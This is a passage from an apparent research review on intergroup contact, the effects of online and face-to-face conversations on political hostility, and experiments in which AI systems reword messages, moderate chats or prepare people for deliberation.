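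In a West Bengal factory, Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that also included Muslims. On tasks that needed constant coordination, the mixed teams produced less, but mixing tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. An employer who separated the groups to raise output on these tasks would have prevented that improvement. Attitudes changed little on tasks that workers could do independently, side by side.

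### Teammates and strangers

Lowe found a larger average effect on outcomes that could include the people participants had met, such as their number of friends from the other group, than on attitudes and behavior toward the group as a whole. The first effect was 0.16 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error, and the second was 0.028. Pettigrew and Tropp had reported that the two were about equal.

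Six months after Mousa's soccer league in Iraq ended, Christians from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely than those from all-Christian teams to be training with Muslims. They were also more likely to vote for a Muslim opponent to receive the league's sportsmanship award. But off the field, playing on a mixed team made no detectable difference to whether Christians attended a mixed social event or donated to a mixed charity.

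Lowe ran cricket leagues for 1,261 men in India and randomly assigned them to teams from a single caste or from several. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. They also befriended and traded with other-caste players who had not been on their team, though these effects were weaker. These new friends and trading partners still belonged to the village community, so it is hard to tell whether the men would have treated a stranger from another caste any better.

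He also assigned the teams' opponents at random. Men who played against men from other castes did not become friendlier, and may have become less friendly, which supports Allport's emphasis on common goals. Competition within a team did not remove the benefit of playing together, which was about the same whether Lowe paid a team for its joint results or paid each player for individual performance.

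Elwert, Keller and Kotsadam randomized seating charts in Hungarian schools, so that chance decided whether a pupil shared a desk with someone from another ethnic group. This would be cheap to repeat for millions of children. The study covered 2,395 pupils and found no detectable effect on discrimination or on friendships between the groups after deskmates had spent roughly 180 hours together. Part of the reason could be that the pupils already shared a classroom, so the experiment tested the effect of sitting closer, not the effect of having any contact at all.

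There are several theories about why goodwill toward the people someone knows doesn't extend to the rest of their group. A man may decide that his teammate is an exception. If so, brief meetings with many members of the group might work better than a long friendship with one. Some psychologists argue that people extend their goodwill only if they are aware during the meeting that the other person belongs to the group and is typical of it. Others would avoid drawing attention to group labels, so that people get used to treating each other as individuals. Lowe notes that modern experiments often avoid mentioning the groups so that participants won't guess the purpose, which may be one reason the experiments find so little change toward the group.

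Grady and colleagues studied communities in Nigeria where farmers and herders were in violent conflict. They assigned ten communities to an 18-month program and five to a comparison group. In the program, mixed committees spent $27,000 on local projects such as wells, residents discussed the conflict in public forums, and leaders received mediation. Afterwards, attitudes in those communities were better, people felt physically safer, and herders were more likely to visit the farmers' markets. Most residents had not taken part in the activities, and the researchers think people changed because they could see cooperation around them. The study covered only fifteen communities and the program combined several activities, so the results can't show how much of the change came from contact.

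### Twelve minutes about a perfect day

Political opponents rarely share a team or a desk for months, and most projects that bring them together offer a single conversation. Santoro and Broockman tested the effect of a conversation with no moderator and no training. Their participants met on video calls, which the researchers count as face-to-face contact.

In the first study, all 478 people described their perfect day to an opponent, but the comparison group wasn't told that their partner was one. The 9-degree gain in warmth (d = 0.34) is therefore the effect of knowing this, which fits the view that people need to notice the group label. Those who knew were also more likely to think that the other side respected their own side (d = 0.45).

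About three months later, Santoro and Broockman repeated the questions. The differences in warmth (d = −0.02) and perceived respect had disappeared.

The second study, with 338 people, repeated the perfect-day conversation with a similar immediate result (d = 0.41) and added two political topics: what people liked about their own party, and what they disliked about the other one. Neither topic reliably made people warmer. Participants who praised their own parties felt much less listened to (d = −0.67). When participants criticized each other's parties, they agreed with their partner's complaints about their own party in many of the recordings, and they came away thinking it more important for the two sides to talk (d = 0.37). Santoro and Broockman did no follow-up on this study, so nobody knows whether that change in attitude lasted.

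They also tested whether warmer feelings would make people better democratic citizens, as many organizations that run such conversations hope. The first study measured nine outcomes, including support for cooperation between the parties in Congress, willingness to vote against a candidate from one's own party who had broken democratic norms, and interest in balanced news. None of them reliably improved. The second study found little more, apart from the new interest in dialogue. Santoro and Broockman suggest that feelings about politicians explain these results. Someone can like a Republican neighbor and still want every Republican senator to lose, and participants warmed to the other party's voters but not reliably to its leaders.

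### Conversations with longer effects

Other researchers have found effects that last. *Talking Across the Aisle* (Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans talked on video about facts relevant to policy. Conversations with the other side reduced affective polarization. The reduction was still there three months later, in a survey that hid its connection to the experiment so that participants were less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to hear. Participants had expected these conversations to be less pleasant than talking to their own side, but Tripodi writes that they enjoyed both equally. But they didn't trust what the other side told them, which kept them from learning from people who often knew things they didn't.

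The most detailed evidence comes from Brazil, where Blattner and Rasocha (2025), in *Breaking the Bubble*, recruited people through advertisements that did not mention politics. They asked participants how much they would need to be paid to talk about politics for 30 minutes with someone from the other side. The average answer was 45 reais (about 8 dollars), twice what they wanted for the same conversation with someone from their own side. Sixty-three percent predicted that a conversation with an opponent would end in a hostile confrontation.

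The researchers then offered 104 reais, about twice the daily minimum wage, and most people accepted. They randomly assigned participants to either a video call with an opponent or a short film about cooking or travel. Of those assigned to a call, 89% stayed for the full half hour and over 40% stayed for more than an hour. Afterwards, 81% had at least some interest in meeting their partner again.

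Right after the call, the gap between participants' feeling-thermometer ratings of their own side and the other side was about 0.4 standard deviations smaller than in the comparison group. Blattner and Rasocha also had people choose who should receive a cash transfer. In the comparison group, 11% chose a well-off household on their own side over a poor one on the other side, compared with 4% of those who had talked to an opponent. Three months later, hostility was still lower. The improvement in ratings had shrunk considerably within the first weeks and then held steady, while the change in how people gave away money was more stable.

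A team that ran workshops for American partisans reports a similar pattern in EGAP's *Q&A with Members Series*, an interview series from a network of governance researchers. The team says the effects on attitudes faded somewhat, but an effect on behavior lasted more than six months, through the start of the pandemic and a bitter presidential election. New habits may persist even after feelings drift back, as they did for the soccer players in Iraq.

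The length of the conversations may be one reason the warmth vanished in one experiment and lasted in others, since the Brazilian calls were at least two and a half times as long as the perfect-day conversations. The comparison groups also differed. Blattner and Rasocha compared a conversation with a film, so their result includes any benefit of friendly talk in general, whereas both of Santoro and Broockman's groups had conversations. Santoro and Broockman also debriefed their participants at the end of the session. If the comparison group learned then that they too had been talking to an opponent, that alone would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

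They could also have missed a small lasting effect. If their follow-up had a standard error of 0.10, roughly the precision of their main immediate result, the data would be compatible with a lasting effect of up to about 0.18. The Brazilian experiment had 848 people in the conversation group alone and could detect smaller effects. But within the first month, Blattner and Rasocha asked participants what they remembered of their conversation, which may have refreshed the memory and helped the effect last.

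The results also depend on who takes part. Of the 4,506 people whom Santoro and Broockman invited to their first study, only about one in ten ended up in a conversation, and they were willing to talk to a stranger on video for little reward. The payments in Brazil brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away. Those who began with above-average hostility improved more than twice as much as the others, and their gains lasted longer. Their conversations were, if anything, slightly worse than the others', but far better than they had expected.

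This fits the argument in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) that contact changes people when it contradicts what they expected of the other side. A Democrat learns little from hearing a Republican defend his party, because she expects that. But he gives her a reason to rethink her view of Republicans if he criticizes his party, or is simply polite for an hour.

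Topic probably matters less than Santoro and Broockman's results suggest. People in Brazil became less hostile even though they discussed politics. In Germany, a 2018 newspaper initiative matched strangers to meet privately and discuss divisive political questions. Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023), in *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization*, compared people whose match agreed to meet with equally willing people whose match did not. A week later, those matched with someone who disagreed with them were less hostile to the other side by 27% of a standard deviation, though their political views had not moved closer together. Those with a like-minded match became more extreme. For *The role of topic choice in cross-partisan conversations*, researchers assigned Republicans and Democrats a wide range of topics for video calls, and the topic explained only 2% of the differences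 in outcome. Conversations tended to go better when people felt that their partner had listened, but this is a correlation, and people who were already warming to their partner may have been more inclined to feel heard.

### The benchmark for an AI mediator

A single conversation between two untrained strangers can reduce hostility by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on the same day. An AI mediator that achieves this has done as well as a twelve-minute conversation about perfect days, but the effect of that conversation was gone three months later. A more demanding test is whether participants are still less hostile after three months, including toward members of the other group they have never met, when asked in a survey they don't connect with the experiment.

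Few trials are large enough to test this. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual level of significance, a simple experiment needs about this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an immediate effect of 0.4 takes 98 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.05, the top of Lowe's range for contact in general, takes about 6,300. A trial with a few hundred users could therefore show an impressive result on the first day and have almost no chance of detecting any effect that remained later.

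The comparison group should also get some other treatment instead of nothing. Blattner and Rasocha showed some Brazilians a short film in which people described their conversations with opponents, along with corrections to common misconceptions about the other side. Immediately afterwards, the film had reduced hostility about as much as the live conversations had. If an AI mediator does no better than this film, the film is better value for money.

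Face-to-face contact has done much less to produce agreement than to reduce hostility. The German conversations did not bring opponents' policy views closer together, the American ones did not reliably do so, and in Brazil only the more hostile or reluctant participants became slightly less extreme. If an AI mediator got opponents to agree on a policy, and to mean the same thing by it three months later, it would have done something none of these conversations did.

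## What survives when contact moves online

Soldiers who share a barracks room see each other's faces, hear each other's voices and can't easily leave when a conversation turns awkward. Two people who type to each other online have none of this, with or without an AI mediator. To judge what the AI adds or takes away, we need to know what effect typed contact has without it.

### Six substitutes for a meeting

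Psychologists have tried many alternatives to bringing people together in person. The table applies six of them to the Democrat and the Republican in the immigration dispute.

| Form | What happens | What is missing compared with a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct online contact | She and he exchange messages or talk on video. | The shared place and, in text, the face and voice |
| E-contact | They work on a set task in a text chat, with a moderator. | The face and voice, and much of the freedom to talk about something else |
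| Extended contact | She learns that another Democrat has a close Republican friend. | Any exchange of her own |
| Imagined contact | She pictures a pleasant conversation with a Republican. | The Republican, and any chance that he surprises her |
| Contact through media characters | She watches a series with a likable Republican in it. | Any reply, since the character doesn't know she exists |
| Virtual reality | He puts on a headset and meets a computer-generated immigrant, or sees himself in an immigrant's body. | Usually a real person, though he has a strong sense of being there |

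Only direct online contact and e-contact reliably give a participant someone from the other side who answers. A chatbot that plays a Republican also answers, but its answers don't come from an actual Republican.

### Contact with nobody there

Imagined contact is the easiest of the six to arrange. Visintin, Rullo and Lo Destro (2024), in *Imagine Being Humble*, had 464 Italian university students imagine a half-hour conversation on a train or bus. Some imagined talking to Mouna, an immigrant from Morocco, and others to Roberta, an Italian stranger. Afterwards, the two groups were equally anxious about meeting immigrants, equally prejudiced, and equally interested in more contact. A third group imagined talking to Mouna but was also told to be curious about her culture and to reflect on privilege. They were less anxious than the others but no less prejudiced. However, the students averaged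 only about 18 on a prejudice scale from 0 to 100, which left little room for a reduction.

Klein and colleagues also found only weak support for imagined contact when they repeated an experiment in dozens of samples in 2014. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* (Tassinari, Aulbach and Jasinskaja-Lahti, 2022) describes a comparison of 17 short exercises meant to weaken automatic preferences for white people over black people. The exercises in taking another person's perspective, which included imagined contact, didn't work. In a later test of nine exercises, all worked at first, but none still worked several hours to several days later. Imagined contact has done better in Italian primary schools. Visintin and colleagues describe a three-session program there that reduced children's automatic prejudice against immigrants.

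Watching or hearing about someone else's contact has a better record. In *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab?* (2015), Lemmer and Wagner combined evaluations of real-world programs, including 25 comparisons made at least a month after a program ended. Bond, Dixon and colleagues report in *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution* (2023) that Lemmer and Wagner found watching contact works about as well as direct contact, and that the benefit lasts. People may learn how to treat the other side by watching someone they identify with. This could explain why the short film in the Brazilian experiment initially did about as well as the live conversations.

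Tassinari and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of virtual reality and concluded that it could improve relations between groups but could also increase prejudice in some circumstances. Pereira da Costa, Bierwiaczonek and Bianchi (2024), in *Does Digital Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?*, combined 88 samples from studies of all kinds of digital contact. Communicating with other people had larger effects than interacting with computer-controlled characters or taking on another virtual body. Most of that research predates chatbots that can hold a real conversation, so it doesn't settle how well those work.

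### How much online contact helps

*Allport meets internet* (Imperato, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) was the first meta-analysis of online contact. It covered 23 studies, with 29 separate effects and 6,576 participants. Contact was associated with lower prejudice by an average of d = 0.36, not far from the 0.43 that Pettigrew and Tropp had found for contact in general. The average was 0.29 in experiments and 0.46 in surveys. That gap could be due to chance, or tolerant people in the surveys may have sought out more contact. Among groups in serious conflict, such as Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, the average was 0.43, so hostility doesn't seem to stop online contact from working.

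The researchers also tested whether 19 features of the studies predicted a larger effect, and only cooperation did. The average effect was 0.35 in experiments that told participants to cooperate and 0.15 in the others. Common goals, support from authorities, the number of sessions and whether participants used text alone or text with pictures or video made no detectable difference. The researchers couldn't test equal status, because participants seemed to have equal status in every study.

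It would be easy to make too much of one success in 19 attempts. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be:

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62

But cooperation could plausibly matter, as working closely together also seemed to in the West Bengal factory. *Defusing political animosity in the United States* (Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz game for Democrats and Republicans based on the idea that people become less hostile when they gain by cooperating.

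Pereira da Costa and colleagues analyzed more samples and found a smaller average effect of 0.25. Neither meta-analysis was limited to preregistered experiments. In research on contact in general, that restriction cut the average effect to almost nothing, so the true effect of online contact is probably smaller than either figure.

Most online contact happens without a researcher arranging it. Bond and colleagues asked 1,030 Black and White people in Britain how often they had good and bad contact with the other group, in person and online. Good contact in person was the most common kind and had the strongest link to low prejudice. Its correlation with prejudice was −0.37 among Black respondents and −0.32 among White respondents, compared with −0.27 and −0.26 for good contact online. The difference was statistically significant only among Black respondents. In-person contact accounted for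 20% of the variation in prejudice among Black respondents and 23% among White respondents, and adding online contact raised each figure by about four percentage points.

But people reported bad contact about as often online as in person, and in a second survey, in Northern Ireland, Catholics reported it more often online. People who move their contact online without supervision may therefore have fewer good encounters but just as many bad ones.

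Online contact may be most useful to groups that live apart and have little chance to meet in person. *Intercultural Friendships with International Students in China* found that Chinese people with more online contact had better attitudes toward international students, but only if they had little contact with them in person. *Face to face versus digital intergroup contact* compared online and face-to-face contact between ethnic groups in a survey of 398 people and found that only face-to-face contact predicted a more positive view of diversity.

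### Trials between groups in conflict

White, Turner and colleagues (2018), in *Improving intergroup relations between catholics and protestants in Northern Ireland via e-contact*, had Catholics and Protestants each complete an online task with a member of the other community. Attitudes improved on both sides, and the improvement was linked to lower anxiety and better expectations of contact. Anxiety is also important in face-to-face contact. The study doesn't show whether the new attitudes last.

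In *Gaming for peace*, Benatov, Berger and Tadmor followed children for longer. The children were sixth-graders at one Jewish and one Palestinian school in Haifa, an Israeli city where the two groups mostly attend separate schools. Half of each class, chosen at random, played the building game Minecraft in teams with children from the other school, while the other half played with their own classmates. The mixed teams began as pairs who had to find clues and escape from a room, and later grew to 23 children rebuilding a damaged village. The children could write to each other in Hebrew or Arabic, and software translated the messages.

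The researchers analyzed results from 89 children. One measure was a scale of negative emotions toward the other group, from 0 to 4. Children in the mixed teams averaged 1.65 before the program, 1.12 just after it and 1.08 six months later. The comparison group went from 1.78 to 2.01 and stayed there, possibly because a Palestinian resident of Haifa had killed a Jewish resident during the program. The gap between the two changes after six months was:

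(1.65 − 1.08) + (2.01 − 1.78) = 0.80 points

More than a quarter of this gap comes from the comparison group getting worse, so the program seems to have protected children from a bad turn of events as well as improving their attitudes. Children in the mixed teams also became more willing to meet, study with and befriend members of the other group, and this lasted six months too. But they didn't report meeting them any more often.

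Not all of this can be credited to online contact. The program had six 90-minute online sessions and two three-hour meetings in person, so the children spent 40% of the scheduled time face to face. At the meetings they played games, performed for each other and exchanged gifts. The experiment can't separate the effect of the meetings from that of Minecraft. The children may also have guessed which answers the adults wanted.

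Walther, Hoter and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-mediated communication and the reduction of prejudice*, studied a year-long, almost entirely online course at nine Israeli teachers' colleges. Students worked on educational technology in groups of two religious Jews, two secular Jews and two Arabs. On a five-point scale, religious Jews' prejudice toward Arabs fell from 2.63 to 1.93, and Muslims' prejudice toward religious Jews fell from 2.70 to 2.08. The course ran from late 2008 to mid-2009, and there was a war in Gaza during that time. But the students had chosen to take the course, and the comparison groups at the start and the end consisted of different people. The researchers last measured prejudice at the end of the course.

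Both projects gave people a shared activity unrelated to the conflict. Walther and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Jews and Arabs argued over live text chat about the conflict itself, and tensions rose.

### A chat with an opponent and a feed of opposing posts

Anonymous online conversations can make political opponents less polarized. In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) built an app for such conversations. They offered Democrats and Republicans money to use it to discuss immigration or gun control with someone from the other party. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same subject. People who chatted ended up less polarized than people who wrote essays, and the improvement tended to be larger when the conversation was more civil.

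The comparison with the essay rules out the possibility that people became less polarized just by thinking harder about gun control, but not that a pleasant chat with anyone would have helped. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appeared. In 2025, Lacko and Prošek reanalyzed the data from Combs and colleagues and reproduced the calculations. But their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, favored an effect for only two of the results.

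Christopher Bail, who worked on the chat app, had earlier tested a simpler idea. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an automated Twitter account that reposted messages from politicians and other opinion leaders on the opposite side. Republicans' policy views became more conservative. Democrats' views became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

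The Twitter users saw far more of the other side's opinions than a short chat could hold, but they had no contact with the other side. A Democrat who reads a Republican senator's post can't ask him what he means, and he won't respond to her objections. He probably wrote it for his own supporters. The two aren't cooperating, and they don't have equal status because he is much more powerful than she is. He is also not much like the Republicans she might meet. In a chat, her partner has to respond to what she has just written. He may concede a point or admit that he isn't sure, which she would hardly expect from a senator's posts.

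The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that conversation caused the difference in their results. Bail and colleagues measured policy views, which barely changed in most of the face-to-face conversations either. Their participants read posts from prominent people for a month, while participants in the chat experiment talked with ordinary citizens. In a cleaner test, one group would read a transcript of what an ordinary opponent wrote, and another group would talk to that person.

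### What anonymity hides

An anonymous chat can hide who the other person is, or it can hide which side they are on. These have different consequences.

There are good reasons to hide people's identities. Imperato and colleagues point out that anonymous people worry less about being judged and may tell each other more. Text also hides clothing, accent and other signs of status. Bond and colleagues cite an experiment with American students in which text-based contact made status more equal. But anonymity also makes people feel less accountable and can make them more hostile, which is one reason to have a moderator.

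Hiding which side someone is on creates a different problem. If a Democrat enjoys a chat with a stranger and never learns that he is a Republican, she has no reason to think better of Republicans. Walther and colleagues credit this point to the psychologists Hewstone and Brown, and the results of the perfect-day video calls are consistent with it.

Some researchers had hoped that online groups could avoid the issue. According to one theory, people who can't see each other start to identify with their online group and forget the groups they belong to elsewhere, so six students would become "our team" instead of Jews and Arabs. Walther and colleagues tested whether this team feeling went with lower prejudice at the end of the course. The correlation was −0.14, indistinguishable from zero, while the correlation between prejudice and wanting individual teammates as friends was −0.45. With only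 about 43 people in the analysis, the difference between these figures could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that people should forget their differences.

Learning more about someone as an individual may not improve attitudes toward their group. In an experiment by Cao and Lin, described by Benatov and colleagues, mainland Chinese people communicated with someone from Hong Kong by video or text. Video improved their attitudes toward that person, while text improved their attitudes toward people from Hong Kong in general. A possible explanation is that people see someone on video as a particular individual, but can more easily see someone they know only through text as a typical member of the group. If so, text could be better than video at changing attitudes toward people one has never met, which is what face-to-face contact does worst.

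One compromise is to hide names and faces but reveal which side each person is on. Learning this could make people anxious or defensive, so when they learn it may matter. The Haifa program told children beforehand that they would be playing with pupils from a Jewish or Palestinian school, then had them work together in three online play sessions before they met in person.

### What a machine in the middle can preserve

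When two opponents talk by text, they lose each other's faces and voices and a shared room, whether or not an AI helps them. Each can still get replies from the other, know that the other is an opponent, and work with him on something. An AI mediator could preserve all three. An AI that plays the opponent, or that collects each side's opinion in private, also removes the opponent's replies.

When the children in Haifa used the translation software, the words a child read were not the words a teammate had written. But a real child had still decided to share a clue or ask for help, and the translation was useful because it conveyed that decision. Software that makes messages more polite could obscure the sender's decision. Part of what a Democrat learns from a courteous Republican is that he chose to be courteous. If she knows that software may have added the courtesy, she may learn much less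 about Republicans. In the chat experiment, civil conversations went with larger improvements, but civility supplied by an AI may not have the same benefit.

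## AI that guides a conversation between people

An AI mediator can help the Democrat and the Republican talk to each other in three ways. It can suggest rewording a message before one of them sends it. It can moderate by managing turns or asking questions. Or it can talk to each of them separately beforehand to prepare them for the conversation. Both still get replies from a real opponent, although the AI may have shaped them.

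### Rewording a message

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested rewording with 1,574 Americans, each of whom chatted online about gun laws with someone who disagreed. In some conversations, only one of the two people had help from GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The first time that person wrote a message of more than four words, the chat program held it back while GPT-3 proposed three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate without agreeing with it, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit it, or send the original. The program then did the same at every second turn, whether or not the message was rude.

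Suppose the Republican types, "You people just want open borders." A restatement might keep his opinion while showing that he heard hers: "It sounds as if you want people who are already here to be able to stay. To me, that amounts to open borders."

Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. On questions about feeling understood and respected, their partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without AI did. The partners also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give opponents the same right to argue for their views that one wants for oneself. The reciprocity questions were about opponents on gun laws in general, so the benefit extended beyond the person they had talked to. People who had the assistant didn't rate the conversation higher, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did.

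The comparison group also talked to an opponent, so these gains come from the rewording rather than from contact itself. Reciprocity rose more in longer conversations, by about 6 points for partners after four rounds of suggestions. But only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted that long, and the comparison assumes that the AI didn't influence who stayed. Views on gun laws moved slightly, but no more with AI help than without it. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again almost three months later. The warmth from the perfect-day video calls had disappeared over a similar period.

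The partners felt better understood partly because of wording that GPT-3 generated. That feeling had some basis, since the writer read the alternatives and picked one, but picking a polite sentence from a list takes less goodwill than writing one.

### Who people choose to talk to

Argyle and colleagues assigned each person a partner, but outside an experiment people can avoid those they disagree with. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) let participants choose whom to talk to. In each session, 6 to 15 Americans split into groups of three or four and discussed a divisive topic by text in four three-minute rounds. After each round, anyone could join another group or start a new one.

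Some sessions had no AI. In others, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, drafted whole messages that participants could send, edit or ignore. An "individual" assistant received only the user's own opinion and was prompted to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". A "relational" assistant also received the opinions of the others in the group and was prompted to acknowledge their points and look for common ground, while staying consistent with the user's view.

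The researchers measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. Take six people, three who want more deportations (scored +1) and three who don't (scored −1), in two groups of three. If each group is unanimous, every pair agrees and the correlation is 1. If each group has two people from one side and one from the other, two pairs agree and four disagree:

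(2 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 6 = −0.33

The correlation therefore differs by 1.33 between the most and least segregated arrangements of these six people. In the real sessions, it fell by 0.135 on average with the relational assistant, or about a tenth of that difference. Without AI, it stayed level or rose slightly. The individual assistant had no detectable effect on the correlation, but the gap in opinion between groups widened faster with it than without AI.

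Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stance. The groups became more mixed because people made different choices about whom to talk to, not because they came to agree. With the relational assistant, 37% of the messages they were responding to came from GPT-4o, and across both kinds of assistance, users made no changes to 96% of the drafts they sent. Some participants may therefore have stayed with opponents because they liked what a language model had written. Huq and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged messages less favorably when they believed AI had helped write them, so the effect might shrink if users grew suspicious.

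In a later experiment, the researchers replaced the drafts with a permanent on-screen instruction to acknowledge others' points, find common ground and be cooperative. Messages became slightly more positive, but the groups became no more mixed. This suggests that an instruction is not enough, although the researchers ran this version about nine months after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to receive drafts or the instruction. They also took no delayed measure, so it is unknown whether participants would have chosen mixed groups the next day.

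### Moderating turns and asking questions

Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, built Sway, a chat platform for students. They explain in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that a teacher chooses the topics and students give their opinions. The platform then pairs students who disagree, and they talk by text.

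An AI called Guide joins every chat. It asks students to clarify vague arguments, points out hidden assumptions, supplies facts and tries to calm tense moments. If a student writes something unconstructive, the platform suggests a more charitable wording. If the student dismisses the suggestion, Guide steps in. After the chat, each student takes a quiz on their partner's arguments.

The published figures come mostly from people who make, promote or fund the platform. Heterodox Academy, which helps develop it, reports in its leaflet *Sway* that more than 11,000 students have used the platform. The leaflet's results are based on over 10,000 pairs of opinions, recorded before and after a chat. Of the students who began at an extreme end of the scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view. The share of students with extreme positions fell by 23%. The leaflet doesn't mention a control group or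 a later measurement of students' opinions.

The lack of a control group is a serious problem here, because a student who starts at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inward. If people's answers waver from one day to the next, some extreme answers will become more moderate without any conversation. The two figures also imply that many students moved the other way. If both count the same extreme positions, then for every 100 students who began at an extreme, 56 left and 77 were there at the end:

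100 − 56 + 33 = 77

So about 33 students must have moved to an extreme for every 56 who left one. Without a control group, we can't know how much of the movement in either direction Sway caused.

Carlson's *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills to College Students?* (2026) adds a little evidence from a pilot in which 120 people talked on Sway to someone with opposing views. After half an hour, they reported being more open to those views and better able to understand someone they disagreed with. Carlson calls the results preliminary. Sway's funder, the Arthur Vining Davis Foundations, says in *Faculty Use AI to Strengthen Civil Discourse in Higher Education* (2026) that a large study will examine whether regular use has similar effects on students.

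The *Online Deliberation Platform* of Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy hosts small-group video discussions. Its automated moderator manages turns more than it questions people. It keeps a queue of speakers, holds the group to a timed agenda and is designed to divide speaking time fairly. The platform follows a method called Deliberative Polling, in which organizers survey citizens, have them discuss an issue in moderated groups, and survey them again. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the developers automated the moderator because they hope to run hundreds of thousands of groups at once and could not train enough people to lead them.

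The developers describe the design in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023), and the parity in the title is their own claim. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, co-written by one of the platform's leaders, asks whether automated moderation can reproduce some of the effects of face-to-face Deliberative Polls. The cleanest way to test this would be to randomly assign groups to a human moderator or the software. Even full parity would mean only that the software moderates as well as a person does, not that opponents had reached a lasting agreement.

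*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes a better-controlled experiment, though not one on divided groups. In it, 221 students discussed topics in nine online threads over four days, with or without AI participants. Without AI, 63% of the students received no reply to what they wrote. With AI, the figure was 27% or 21%, depending on whether the AI participants had been given human-like personas. Some of the replies presumably came from the AI, but the students' own contributions also covered a wider range of ideas with AI than without it.

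### Preparing people before they meet

An AI can also help people prepare for a conversation without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and federal funding for public broadcasting.

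Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to help them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was also instructed not to praise or criticize their position or try to make it less extreme. A second group answered the same questions in writing without AI, and a third watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

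Li and colleagues judged these discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. Li's team adapted the index for online chat and used a language model to give every relevant message seven scores.

| What the model scores | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete reasons |
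| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups the policy affects | 0: is only negative about them | 2: says something positive |
| Respect for others' proposals | 0: is only negative about them | 2: says something positive |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges their value |
| Constructive politics | 0: only defends a position | 2: seeks a compromise on the policy itself |

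A message that says only "I'm against it" would score about 3 in total, because saying nothing about groups or proposals counts as implicit respect. Suppose the Democrat instead writes: "You're right that the courts are slow. But if we deport people who have jobs, farms lose their workers. Could we give those people legal status and speed up the other cases?" That would score about 11. The index measures reasons, respect and attempts at compromise, but not whether anyone agrees.

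Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or reflected alone (d = 0.27). Reflection without AI had no detectable benefit. The gain over the video was only 0.23 points on the index, which counts as a small-to-moderate effect because the groups' averages were close together. None of the seven individual scores rose reliably compared with the video. The improvement was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38), which is encouraging for a mediator.

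One language model, Google's Gemma 4, both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. If participants picked up some of Gemma's way of arguing, it may have scored them generously. A second model, also from Google, gave the groups similar scores. Human raters scored 108 messages, and their totals correlated with Gemma's at 0.70. On respect for the groups affected, the correlation was only 0.05, partly because almost every message got the same score on that item.

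The preparation also slightly affected how people saw their opponents. Before the discussion, participants who had talked to the chatbot reported more empathy for people with the opposite view than those who had reflected alone (d = 0.15). They also reported a better understanding of opponents' reasons than participants in the other two conditions did. After the discussion, most of these differences were no longer reliable, perhaps because the conversation had taught the others the same things. Opinions on the policies changed by about the same amount in all three conditions. The researchers did not follow up with participants after the session.

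The kind of question the AI asks matters. In *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, people became slightly more polarized on immigration and tariffs after an AI interviewer asked them to justify their answers. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who reflected alone also ended up slightly more extreme than those who watched the video. If an AI keeps asking the Democrat why she favors legal status, she may just rehearse her case. The chatbot's prompt discouraged repeating such questions and suggested asking how a policy would work in practice, step by step, which can show people how much they don't know.

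### Does AI improve only the tone?

These uses of AI may make disagreement more pleasant without changing its substance. People's policy views moved no more with AI help than without it, whether GPT-3 reworded messages or a chatbot prepared people for discussion. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary the reasons, tone and willingness to compromise in political arguments, then asked Americans and Britons to reply. Improving all three made people 1.6 to 2 times as likely to write a high-quality reply and more open to other views, but didn't change their political attitudes.

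But giving reasons also improved the replies, and reasons are part of the substance of a debate. People who give better reasons and listen to their opponents' reasons improve that substance as well as the tone, even if their opinions don't change.

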